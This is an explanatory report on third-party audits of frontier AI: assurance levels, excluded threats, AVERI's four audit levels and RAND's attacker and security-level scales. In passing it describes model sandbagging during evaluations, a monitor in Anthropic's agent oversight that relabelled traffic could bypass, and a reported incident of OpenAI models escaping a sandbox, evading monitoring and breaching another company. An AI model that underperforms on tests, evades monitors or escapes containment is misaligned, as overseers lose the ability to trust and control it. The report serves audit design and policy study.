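# Assurance levels and excluded threats in third-party audits of frontier AI

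## What an assurance level says and what an exclusion leaves out

In a third-party audit, an independent organisation examines the systems and practices of an AI developer, called the auditee. Most proposals for such audits concern frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems whose performance is within about a year of the best. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the auditor two tasks. The first is to verify the company's own claims about safety and security, such as how much computing power went into a training run, and the second is to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require access to non-public information.

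Views differ on how independent a third party has to be. The EU Cybersecurity Act bars bodies that certify digital products and services from designing, supplying, owning or maintaining what they assess, from consulting on it, and from tying their top managers' pay to the results. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) requires only that assessors be outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system.

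The word "assurance" also has a loose and a strict use. The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) applies it to any way of measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of an AI system. Kim and colleagues reserve it for work that covers a company's processes as well as its results and aims more at improvement than at catching faults. Accountants use the word more narrowly still, and it is assurance in their sense that comes in levels.

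### Limited and reasonable assurance

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), gives the accountants' definitions. It covers assurance on almost anything except past financial statements, from sustainability to compliance with a law. An engagement has at least three parties: the one responsible for the subject, the practitioner who examines it, and the intended users, who will rely on the report. The practitioner collects evidence and writes a conclusion meant to raise the users' confidence.

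How much confidence an audit provides depends on what the IAASB calls engagement risk, the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate conclusion when the auditee's information contains a material misstatement. A misstatement is material, roughly, if the error or omission is large enough to matter to the users. Under reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces engagement risk to an acceptably low level and concludes in positive form that, in the auditor's opinion, the entity has complied with the law in all material respects. Under limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk, does less work, and writes that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the entity has not complied. The auditor may examine fewer items, rely more on questions to staff and on broad trends in the data, and test few or none of the company's internal controls.

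The IAASB sets no numerical threshold for limited or reasonable assurance and leaves the level to professional judgment. Limited assurance must at least be likely to raise users' confidence by a clearly more than inconsequential amount, and it can extend to just below reasonable assurance. Reasonable assurance is still short of certainty because auditors test samples, internal controls have limits, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Brundage and colleagues build on this tradition with four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which range from "limited" to "very high".

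### Two scales

An assurance level describes how thoroughly the auditor searched, not how demanding the question was. The IAASB says explicitly that criteria, the benchmarks against which an auditor measures the subject, are unsuitable for a limited assurance engagement if they are unsuitable for a reasonable one, and vice versa.

In security, the benchmark usually includes an attacker, and attackers vary widely in strength, which gives a second scale alongside assurance. Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, defines the two separately. Assurance is the grounds for confidence that a product meets its security requirements. Attack potential is the effort needed to exploit a weakness in the product, which depends on expertise, resources, motivation and opportunity. For AI companies, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research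 organisation RAND drew up five security levels for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The attackers they considered range from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, one co-author's company.

An audit can rank high on one of the two scales and low on the other. Suppose two AI companies each commission an audit of how they protect their model weights. The first company's auditors spend fourteen months there. They read the access-control code, interview staff in every department, and try to break in with tools that any hobbyist could download. Every attempt fails, and they conclude with great confidence that the weights are safe from amateurs. The second company has designed its defences to stop a foreign intelligence service. Its auditors spend three weeks on the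 design documents, hold four interviews, and report that they saw no reason to think the defences would fail against such a service.

The first company has high assurance that it meets a low security standard, while the second has a higher standard but only low assurance of meeting it, so the two results can't be ranked on a single scale. Both audits give a customer who worries about state espionage little evidence, because the first did not cover that threat and the second barely examined it.

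Official labels tend to combine the depth of an evaluation with the strength of the attackers considered. Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) contains seven evaluation assurance levels, which balance confidence against the cost and feasibility of obtaining it. The levels rise with the rigour, scope or depth of the evaluator's work, but the lowest is also meant for cases where the threats to security do not look serious, so it partly reflects a judgment about attackers. The EU Cybersecurity Act goes further by using the single label "high" for both. A certificate at that level requires an evaluation that aims to minimise the risk of state-of-the-art attacks by actors "with significant skills and resources", as quoted in Prighter's *Cybersecurity Certification Framework*.

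### Exclusions, assumptions and untested areas

A favourable report can leave a threat unexamined in three ways, and readers need to distinguish them to judge how much weight to give the result.

An exclusion is something that the auditor or the standard explicitly does not cover. The Common Criteria, for example, have no criteria for the inherent quality of cryptographic algorithms. An exclusion may be sensible, but it can also make a company look better than it is. The IAASB gives the example of a company that hires an auditor to report only on programmes with good environmental outcomes, leaving out more significant programmes with worse ones. Before accepting a job, the auditor should therefore consider which aspects the company wants to leave out and why. A narrow scope can also keep an audit from achieving its purpose. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a 2026 article from the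 Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), cites a 2021 New York City law that mandates audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

An assumption is something the auditor takes as true without testing it. Typical assumptions in a Common Criteria evaluation are that users will not write down their passwords, or that nobody will connect the product to an untrusted network. Evaluators do not test these "in any way", and if one fails in practice, the product may no longer deliver all of its protection. Assumptions may concern only the product's surroundings, never its own behaviour, because an evaluation would establish nothing if the evaluators assumed that the product was sound. AI audits do not always follow this rule. At the second of Brundage and colleagues' four levels, the auditor assumes that the company being audited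 is not actively deceiving anyone.

An untested area is one inside the declared scope that the auditor did not examine, perhaps because time ran out, the records no longer existed, or the company refused access. Accountants call this a "scope limitation", a confusing term because it sounds like an exclusion. If the missing evidence could matter, the auditor must qualify the conclusion with an "except for", decline to give one, or withdraw. An auditor who lacks the evidence for reasonable assurance also may not relabel the job as a limited assurance engagement.

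The same threat can fall under any of the three. For example, an employee might copy model weights onto a private drive. One report might exclude theft by staff from its scope, another might assume that administrators are trustworthy, and a third might cover theft by staff even though the auditor never received the access logs. All three reports have the same gap in evidence, but it is easier to find in some than in others. Assumptions are the hardest to find because auditors often leave them unwritten.

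### Three adversaries

How much an omission matters depends on who might take advantage of it. Three quite different adversaries come into question for an AI company.

The most familiar threat is an attacker who wants to steal or tamper with something. The attacker may be an outsider or an insider who misuses authorised access. The Common Criteria count both as threat agents and give as one example a system administrator who violates users' privacy. Such an attacker works against the company's defences and normally has no reason to interfere with the audit, so the auditor's evidence is genuine, though it may be incomplete.

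The second is an auditee that deceives its auditor. A company might hide a training run, show only its best evaluation results, or keep a second version of a system with the safeguards removed. The IAASB's definition of a misstatement covers intentional ones as well as mistakes, so detecting deception is in principle part of the auditor's job, but deception takes much more work to find than a mistake does. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at their two lower levels to catch some errors but to be less likely to catch fraud. Auditors ask the company to confirm in writing that it has handed over everything relevant. They must check such statements against their other evidence, but a company that lies carefully will keep the two consistent.

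The third is the model, which may perform worse in a test of dangerous abilities than it could, or behave more cautiously there than in ordinary use. Researchers call strategic underperformance of this kind sandbagging. Unlike fraud by the company, sandbagging can mislead the company's own staff. Their written statements are then honest but wrong, and an auditor who looks for signs of lying will find none.

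Excluding theft from an audit leaves a gap in one place and doesn't affect the other findings. Deception by the company or sandbagging by the model corrupts the evidence the auditor relies on, so it can make findings wrong even on matters that were in scope. Accountants call such effects "pervasive" because they are not confined to particular parts of a subject. Assuming good faith therefore omits much more than most exclusions do, although reports usually give it less space, or none.

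### One conclusion taken apart

Brundage and colleagues offer a sample sentence for an audit at their lowest assurance level: "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence" of the system being consistently able to help with new kinds of cyberattack. A quick reader may miss that this finding is limited to what the auditors could detect in three weeks with API access.

The claim is negative, as in limited assurance, and describes the results of the search rather than the system itself. It is also narrow, because a system that helped only occasionally, or only with known attacks, would not contradict it. Nor does it specify whom the system might help. Help that makes a beginner dangerous is different from help that a state's own hackers would find useful, so the conclusion can't be placed on a scale of attacker capability.

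The method is an "evaluation", a term that could cover many different procedures. At this level, Brundage and colleagues have in mind the auditor's private test suites plus some red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke the behaviour that the safeguards should prevent. The IAASB requires every assurance report to summarise the procedures, ordinarily in more detail for limited assurance, because a statement that the auditor found no problems means little to readers who don't know what the auditor checked.

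The audit's conclusion covers a three-week period that has already ended. Developers constantly change the instructions, filters and tools around a model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

Access was through an API, the interface by which outside programs send a model requests and receive its answers. Auditors with this access see the model's inputs and outputs, but not its internal workings. In the arrangement that Brundage and colleagues describe, the auditor can also switch off the safety classifiers that block certain inputs and outputs, which allows a much more thorough test than an ordinary customer could run. Readers cannot tell from the phrase "API access" alone whether the auditor had this additional control.

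The sample sentence also omits the auditor's assumptions that the version tested is the one the public will use, that a more skilful tester would not have drawn much more out of the model, that the company's account of its system is true, and that the model did not deliberately underperform. Nor does it mention the limits that Brundage and colleagues state openly: an audit at this level cannot detect intentional concealment, abilities that only sophisticated methods bring out, or systems that the company has not disclosed.

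An auditor would report a clean result in the same words however likely the tests were to reveal a dangerous ability, but that likelihood determines how much the result should reassure a reader. Suppose that, before the audit, a reader puts the chance that the system has the ability at 30%, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would reveal a real ability 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the reader's estimate to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.70), or about 4%. If they would reveal it only 20% of the time, the estimate falls to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.70), or about 26%. If the model reliably underperforms in tests, the estimate stays at 30%.

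The sentence would be true in all three cases, but it could still mislead readers. Brundage and colleagues describe a related failure that they call an abstraction error. An auditor correctly finds that a company's flagship product is well controlled, and readers take the finding to cover the whole company, including a riskier system that nobody examined. In the sense that matters for exclusions, a misleading report is a true report that leads a reasonable reader to a false belief. This definition doesn't cover audits that get their facts wrong or readers who skip the page on scope, but it does cover readers who read every page and fail to supply an assumption that the auditor never wrote down. It matters most for limited assurance. A positive conclusion, such as that a company has complied with a law, can be false, but when auditors conclude only on what they came across, the conclusion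 stays true whatever they didn't see, so it can fail in almost no way except by misleading readers.

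## Audit levels set by access, time and cost

The four AI Assurance Levels come from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. Brundage describes its purpose in *The Launch of AVERI* as making third-party audits of frontier AI "effective and universal". By its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. AVERI cannot require anyone to use the levels, and Brundage and colleagues call them preliminary sketches that later work should specify more exactly.

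Assurance levels indicate how much confidence an audit provides, but in practice they differ in how much access the company gives the auditors, how long the audit takes and how much it costs.

| Level | Length | Access to the model | Loose cost estimate | What auditors still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box | $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of what the company states |
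| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box | $1 million or more | Samples are representative; the company is not actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box | Several million dollars a year | Monitoring works; at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | White-box, plus checks on the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Long-studied cryptography holds; nobody has a wholly new way to cheat |

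Black-box access is the API access described earlier. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the numerical activity inside the network, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights. Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs. They think automation could lower costs, but that auditors may need to spend more on computing power as the stakes rise.

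### What auditors do at each level

An AAL-1 audit covers a single system. The company provides API access, written statements, an organisation chart and a limited amount of non-public information about the system. The auditors run private tests, do some red-teaming, read the documents and interview key staff about who reports to whom. One evaluation organisation or a small team can do the audit, under lighter independence rules than at the higher levels. The auditors should find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures of the safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documentation. They cannot tell whether staff follow the documents in practice, and they also have the blind spots already described, such as deliberate concealment. The sentence quoted earlier about three weeks and novel cyberattacks is the sample conclusion for this level.

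At AAL-2, the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They see samples of training logs, records of how the company allocates computing power, information on past incidents, and the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. They rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations, examine the model without its safeguards, and use its internals to look for sandbagging. They also compare statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models to confirm that they match. The auditors are accredited organisations that must observe cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditor and auditee, avoid depending on one client for revenue, and disclose their terms of engagement.

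In the areas it examines, an audit at this level should expose negligence, cherry-picked evaluation results, basic security failures, and gaps between policy and practice. It can miss secret training runs, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas the auditors did not sample. In the sample conclusion, the auditors report that they reproduced the company's capability evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release gate, the checks a model must pass before launch. Unlike the AAL-1 sample conclusion, this is a positive statement of fact, but it covers only one launch.

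At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope by default. A lead auditor stays for years, brings in specialist subcontractors, and can examine any system or decision, interview anyone relevant and read internal communications about safety as they happen. The auditors monitor the models automatically and check compute accounts, which record how the company uses its computing power. A large secret training run would show up there as unexplained use. If something material changes, the certification degrades automatically. Several accredited auditors take part, an oversight body reads the unredacted reports, and someone other than the company must fund the audit.

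Auditors at this level should detect most concealment, except for extremely sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself, collusion among several parties, and hardware tampered with before it arrived. In the sample conclusion, the auditors have continuous visibility into all major training runs and find no undisclosed run above an agreed threshold, which does not rule out a secret run just below it.

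AAL-4 uses methods from arms control. Several independently selected teams have full access to the organisation, inspect buildings at short notice, and destroy hardware samples to look for tampering. They get further evidence from tamper-evident logs and from chips that can prove which code they ran. Whistleblowers can earn bounties for reporting unaccounted-for computing power, and separate testers attack the verification tools. Governments would probably have to take part, and some auditors might need security clearances. The aim is to catch even fairly small hidden training runs, and secret copies of systems with the safeguards removed. Brundage and colleagues still exclude wholly novel evasion techniques and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography. In their sample conclusion, the auditors confirm that the company has kept to agreed limits on training models for dangerous capabilities,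 "even accounting for potential evasion attempts". The level is meant for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

### Four ways to be right about a part and wrong about the company

The levels also differ in how many abstraction errors they rule out. Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds, all of which can occur without anyone lying.

Portfolio blindness is the term for the earlier case, in which the flagship product was well controlled but nobody examined a riskier system. Configuration drift makes an audit result out of date, for instance when the company connects the same model to a new tool after the audit.

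A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe, which the paper calls non-compositional safety. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm when a program chains together many of its actions over hours or days. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem that the evaluator METR found in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents. The monitor checked only traffic that another component had labelled as coming from a particular tool, so changing a single setting relabelled the traffic and let it bypass the monitor. An auditor who tested only how well the monitor judged the traffic it received would have had no reason to notice the gap.

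The fourth error is boundary mismatch. A company may guard its public API well with logins, rate limits and abuse detection, but leave the servers that store the weights less secure. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the protections the auditors tested.

AAL-1 rules out only a few of these errors, such as mistaking a test of the bare model for a test of the whole system. AAL-2 auditors look at more of the company and can exclude some configuration drift by matching the audited model to the deployed one. The range of remaining errors becomes narrow and well defined only at AAL-3. An AAL-1 or AAL-2 report can therefore mislead a reader who takes it as a verdict on the company, even if the company is honest.

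### The adversary is mainly the auditee

Auditors trust the company less at each higher level. At AAL-1 they take its statements largely at face value. At AAL-2 they check many of those statements but assume that nobody is deliberately deceiving them. At AAL-3 they expect some concealment, but a sceptic who thinks the company would exploit any opening would still not rely on their report when the stakes are very high. At AAL-4 they plan for a company that has ample resources and uses them to cheat.

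The assumption at AAL-2 is weaker than assuming the company is honest, because auditors who rerun evaluations can catch a company that published only its best ones. The assumption matters most for sampling. If a company has 40 AI systems, two of which run without their safeguards, auditors with time to examine ten have about a 44% chance of picking at least one of the two if they choose at random. If the company chooses the ten, or leaves the two off the inventory, the chance falls to zero. The auditors' working papers may look much the same in all these cases.

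The levels do not account for outside attackers in the same way. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover information security as one of four risk areas, but none of their levels specifies whether a company's defences should stop an amateur or a foreign intelligence service. They note that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. By the same logic, an AAL-4 report on security might cover only amateur attackers, as the first company's audit did in the earlier example.

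The audited model gets more attention, though less than the company. Auditors look for sandbagging at AAL-2 and above. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could undermine an audit through very sophisticated scheming, and they wanted stronger techniques ready by then. That July, OpenAI models in an internal test exploited a weakness in their sandbox, evaded the company's monitoring, and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. AAL-3 auditors trust that monitoring works, but a capable model might defeat a monitor without anyone at the company knowing. The July incident is not evidence that the models tried to fool an auditor.

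### Why the recommended levels leave fraud out

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The second group might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. Auditors cannot rule out fraud at either level.

The main reason is feasibility. In January 2026 the authors judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They also worried that demanding the impossible from a small profession would encourage auditors to cut corners. Even an AAL-1 engagement, which would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards, provides evidence that a company's self-assessment does not. Cost is also a factor, but a million dollars or so is unlikely to deter a leading AI developer, and companies worry more about exposing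 trade secrets.

These are good reasons to start with low assurance levels, but they do not show that those levels are sufficient. Brundage and colleagues themselves suggest higher levels where companies have strong incentives to cut corners, and few industries seem to fit that description better than one racing to release the most capable model. Their recommendation is based more on what auditors could do in 2026 than on what the risk would justify.

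A hypothetical example shows how a clean AAL-2 audit changes the estimated risk. Before the audit, a reader puts the chance of a serious problem at 20%, with 15% from carelessness and 5% from deliberate concealment. The auditors would catch 80% of the careless problems and none of the concealed ones. After a clean report, the chance of a careless problem is 0.03 / 0.88, or about 3%, and the chance of a concealed one is 0.05 / 0.88, or about 6%. The audit is useful because the total risk has fallen by more than half. But the chance of concealment has risen slightly and now accounts for most of the remaining risk, so the report gives no reassurance to a reader who mainly fears that the company is dishonest.

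### Whether more access means more assurance

Ranking audits by access makes sense only if auditors who see more also find more. They may not, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this experimentally. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far into the audited model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and the auditor's own size, which stood for computing power.

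One task was to estimate how much a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different amounts of unfairness and allowed 4 to 100 queries per estimate. More queries and larger auditors improved the estimates more than deeper access did.

Another task simulated a dishonest developer who sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Across 1,500 small classifiers, the auditor's access was decisive. Access to the layers nearest the input helped most, presumably because they retain the clearest traces of what the model actually processed.

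The last task was to detect lies by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The first hidden layer that the auditor could see was crucial, while extra data and computing power helped modestly. For kinds of lie that had not appeared in training, more access did not always improve detection, but more computing power still did.

Two of the three tasks used toy models, and no human auditor read a document or interviewed anyone, so the results do not carry over directly to a months-long audit. Other methods might also get more out of the same resources. Still, the pattern fits a scale designed mainly to guard against deception by the auditee, since access mattered most where the developer cheated. It fits less well when the developer is honest and the auditor only needs to measure something. In that case, an auditor with API access and a large query budget might do better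 than one with grey-box access and a small budget. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors need enough computing power, but they do not grade it by level.

Treating model access, information about the model, and time separately would avoid some of this trouble. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and defines three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which run from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. Unlike an AAL, an AL describes what the evaluators received, not how confident they are.

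The two scales do not match. AAL-1 auditors receive logits, the raw scores from which a model picks its next word. Brundage and colleagues call this black-box access, but Charnock and colleagues class the closely related log-probabilities as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues also report that evaluators often get days, not weeks, and the longest time frame in their survey of options starts at 20 working days, roughly where AAL-1 begins. A reader who learns that an evaluator had "black-box" access, or worked at "level 1", needs to know whose definition applies.

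Other critics point to gaps that more access would not fix. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that neither the AALs nor the other audit schemes it discusses test whether a company's staff understand their own systems. This gap matters as AI takes over more of the research. Every level includes interviews, but honest employees who do not understand what the AI systems doing their research have built will give confident and wrong answers.

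Brundage and colleagues also leave out false alarms. They list what auditors can and cannot detect at each level, but not how often auditors would report a problem that does not exist. The later protocol in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which grades audits by the auditor's independence, has the same flaw. The paper acknowledges this and notes that a rubric that counts only missed faults will always favour more auditing.

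### Who pays the auditor

Much of the public criticism of AI audits concerns incentives. Scholl's argument in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* is relevant to the AALs, though he does not mention them by name. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-certified credit rating agencies to grade packages of loans, and if one agency refused a package the top grade, the bank could go to a more lenient competitor. Scholl expects the same from a market of licensed AI auditors, because refusing business costs an auditor money immediately, while the penalty for lax work comes years later, if at all.

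Brundage and colleagues hold that an auditor's payment must never depend on the audit's result, but they concede that this is not enough, since the auditor may still hope for future work from the same client. They propose a supervisory body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one the United States created for company auditors after the Enron scandal. They also want progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit.

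Their levels, however, require funding from a source other than the company only at AAL-3. At the two levels they recommend for now, the company may choose and pay the auditor, and auditors also assume the most good faith. An auditor who wants to keep a client could help the company without falsifying anything, just by not asking for one more set of logs, and the report could truthfully carry the same label.

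The conflict was still a concern in October 2026, when Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) quoted a California legislator who was concerned that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. A month earlier, CDT warned that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

### The forecasts against events

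Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

AAL-2 appears to be running late. Charnock and colleagues found in their September paper on embedded assessments that most outside evaluators still tested models through an API. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside a company with access like an employee's. The first two lasted three weeks and six days respectively, far short of the months that AAL-2 requires. A METR pilot with four companies came closer in that it examined how the companies used AI agents internally and not just a product, but its assessment window was a single month, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February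 to March 2026)* (2026). A customer in mid-2026 therefore could not cite any of these cases as a complete AAL-2 audit. The forecast could still be right, because a level can be technically ready before anyone uses it.

Some methods for protecting both developers' and evaluators' secrets during audits have advanced. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity test whose secure computation took just over a minute, and a Google DeepMind arrangement that keeps an evaluator's test questions hidden from Google.

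Audit institutions are developing more slowly. AAL-2 calls for accredited auditors, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still recommending accreditation. In September, California passed laws on standards for verification organisations and a registry of evaluators, but an expert group was still considering whether the state should define an adequate audit. Illinois went further in July, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). That requirement does not begin until January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

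The most promising development for AAL-3 came in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-like access, which in Anthropic's case would be ongoing. Brundage and colleagues had mentioned embedded auditors as a low-tech way to keep assurance current, but Charnock and colleagues object that neither Brundage's group nor others had set out what such work would involve. Charnock and colleagues propose continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and access to any further information evaluators request, unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse.

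That reservation alone keeps the proposal below AAL-3, at which auditors can examine whatever they like. Actual audits may fall lower still. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, which Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he argued that they did not amount to the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo Research, which does such work itself, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators get too few resources or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. An AAL-3 audit in early 2027 would require a company to give up its veto over access and someone other than the company to pay for the audit.

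AAL-4 depends more on research, because auditors would need technical proof of what every chip a company uses is doing. Verifiable inference means proving that a particular model produced a given output. In September 2026, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* still described it as not ready for production use at frontier scale.

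## Levels set by the strength of the attacker

The AALs grade the auditor's work but do not specify what the company's defences should withstand. Security engineers usually specify the strongest attacker that a system is meant to stop. They treat the company as the victim and an outsider or insider as the attacker. Later work on AI security builds on the scale that Nevo and colleagues set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024).

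### Five classes of attacker

The scale sorts attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure |
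| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure; insiders have access instead |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100, including spies and burglars as well as hackers | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber powers | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

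One organisation can appear in several classes, because the classes describe operations rather than the groups that run them. A capable hacker group that attacks at random counts as OC2. The top cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. A company that claims to be safe from a particular country's hackers therefore needs to say how high a priority stealing its weights would be for them.

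Each class of attacker includes the abilities of the weaker ones, a ranking that describes hackers better than insiders. A disgruntled researcher may have no budget and no hacking skills but can already log in to sensitive systems. Nevo and colleagues put insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate. As a result, a company can reach security level 2 (SL2) without defences designed to stop its own staff. RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks to a system at that level, which the label "SL2" alone does not show.

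### How the attack methods are scored

To work out what each class could do, Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, and scored each one for each class. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%.

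Social engineering, or tricking staff into giving something away, scores 3 for amateurs and 5 for OC3 and above. Getting an agent hired by the company scores 1 for the first three classes, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. A military takeover scores only 2, even for OC5.

RAND treats a vector as feasible for a class if it scores above 1. By that rule, 10 of the 38 vectors are feasible for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The biggest increase is from OC2, a lone professional, to OC3, a well-funded gang or an insider. Nine vectors become feasible only at OC4 or OC5 (RAND counts eight in the report's text), so a company that plans only for criminals has no reason to defend against them. They include planted employees and side-channel attacks, which pick up secrets from signals that a machine leaks as it works.

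The scores assume a typical technology company with the most basic protections, so they do not show how a well-defended company would fare. Success means only that the attacker has made progress towards the weights. An attack with a 10% chance of success gets a low score of 1, but ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once.

The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two strongest classes. Many with a national security background said the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. Any estimate based on detected attacks would therefore be too low, especially for the strongest attackers.

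### What the security levels promise

Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, corresponds to the attacker class with the same number. A system at SL1 "can likely thwart" amateur attempts. At SL4 it can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber powers, and at SL5 it "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of their top-priority operations. The wording gets weaker as the attacker gets stronger, so a higher level also means less certainty that the system will stop the attacker it is rated against.

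RAND's benchmark for each level lists the measures that experts consider the minimum. Defences against an attack vector generally first appear at the lowest level whose attacker could feasibly use it, though the experts then adjusted the lists. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Examples of protective measures | Examples of testing |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Multifactor authentication, access logs | Internal reviews |
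| SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres | Mandatory external reviews, rewards for reporting flaws |
| SL3 | Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security | An elite outside team that sees the design and code and also tests insider threats |
| SL4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers | Attempts to extract the weights, testers who have dealt with intelligence agencies |
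| SL5 | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use, eight independent layers | An active search for flaws that nobody has reported |

An auditor can check whether a company has these measures, but it is much harder to check whether they would stop the attacker. The experts disagreed about that for SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. An auditor who confirms every measure on the SL4 list has shown that the company did what a group of experts in 2024 considered about right. This is useful evidence, but it does not show that an OC4 attack would fail.

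The analysis also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state acting in secret. RAND notes that a company's weights would be much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

### A standard for the top level

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, now wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft of the requirements. These focus on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and are written as additions to an existing catalogue of American government security controls.

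The draft calls for a network with no outside connections. Inside it, the most sensitive models sit in "weight enclaves", where only approved and signed code can run. A physical limit on outgoing data is supposed to stop theft even if every other defence fails. For example, copying two terabytes of model weights over a link limited to one megabit per second would take about 185 days.

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state. Their draft standard also requires companies to screen incoming data for hidden attacks, but they acknowledge that the best available methods do not work against sophisticated adversaries, so a company could comply and still be vulnerable to an attack the standard names.

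The model itself can also be the adversary at this level. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned AI that sabotages research or copies itself out of the network as a kind of insider. They expect defences against states to help a good deal against this threat, but the first version contains no measures specific to it.

### Protecting ideas as well as weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. Its five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same five classes of attacker. The paper identifies 44 attack vectors, six of them new, including eliciting secrets in conversation and reading a researcher's screen.

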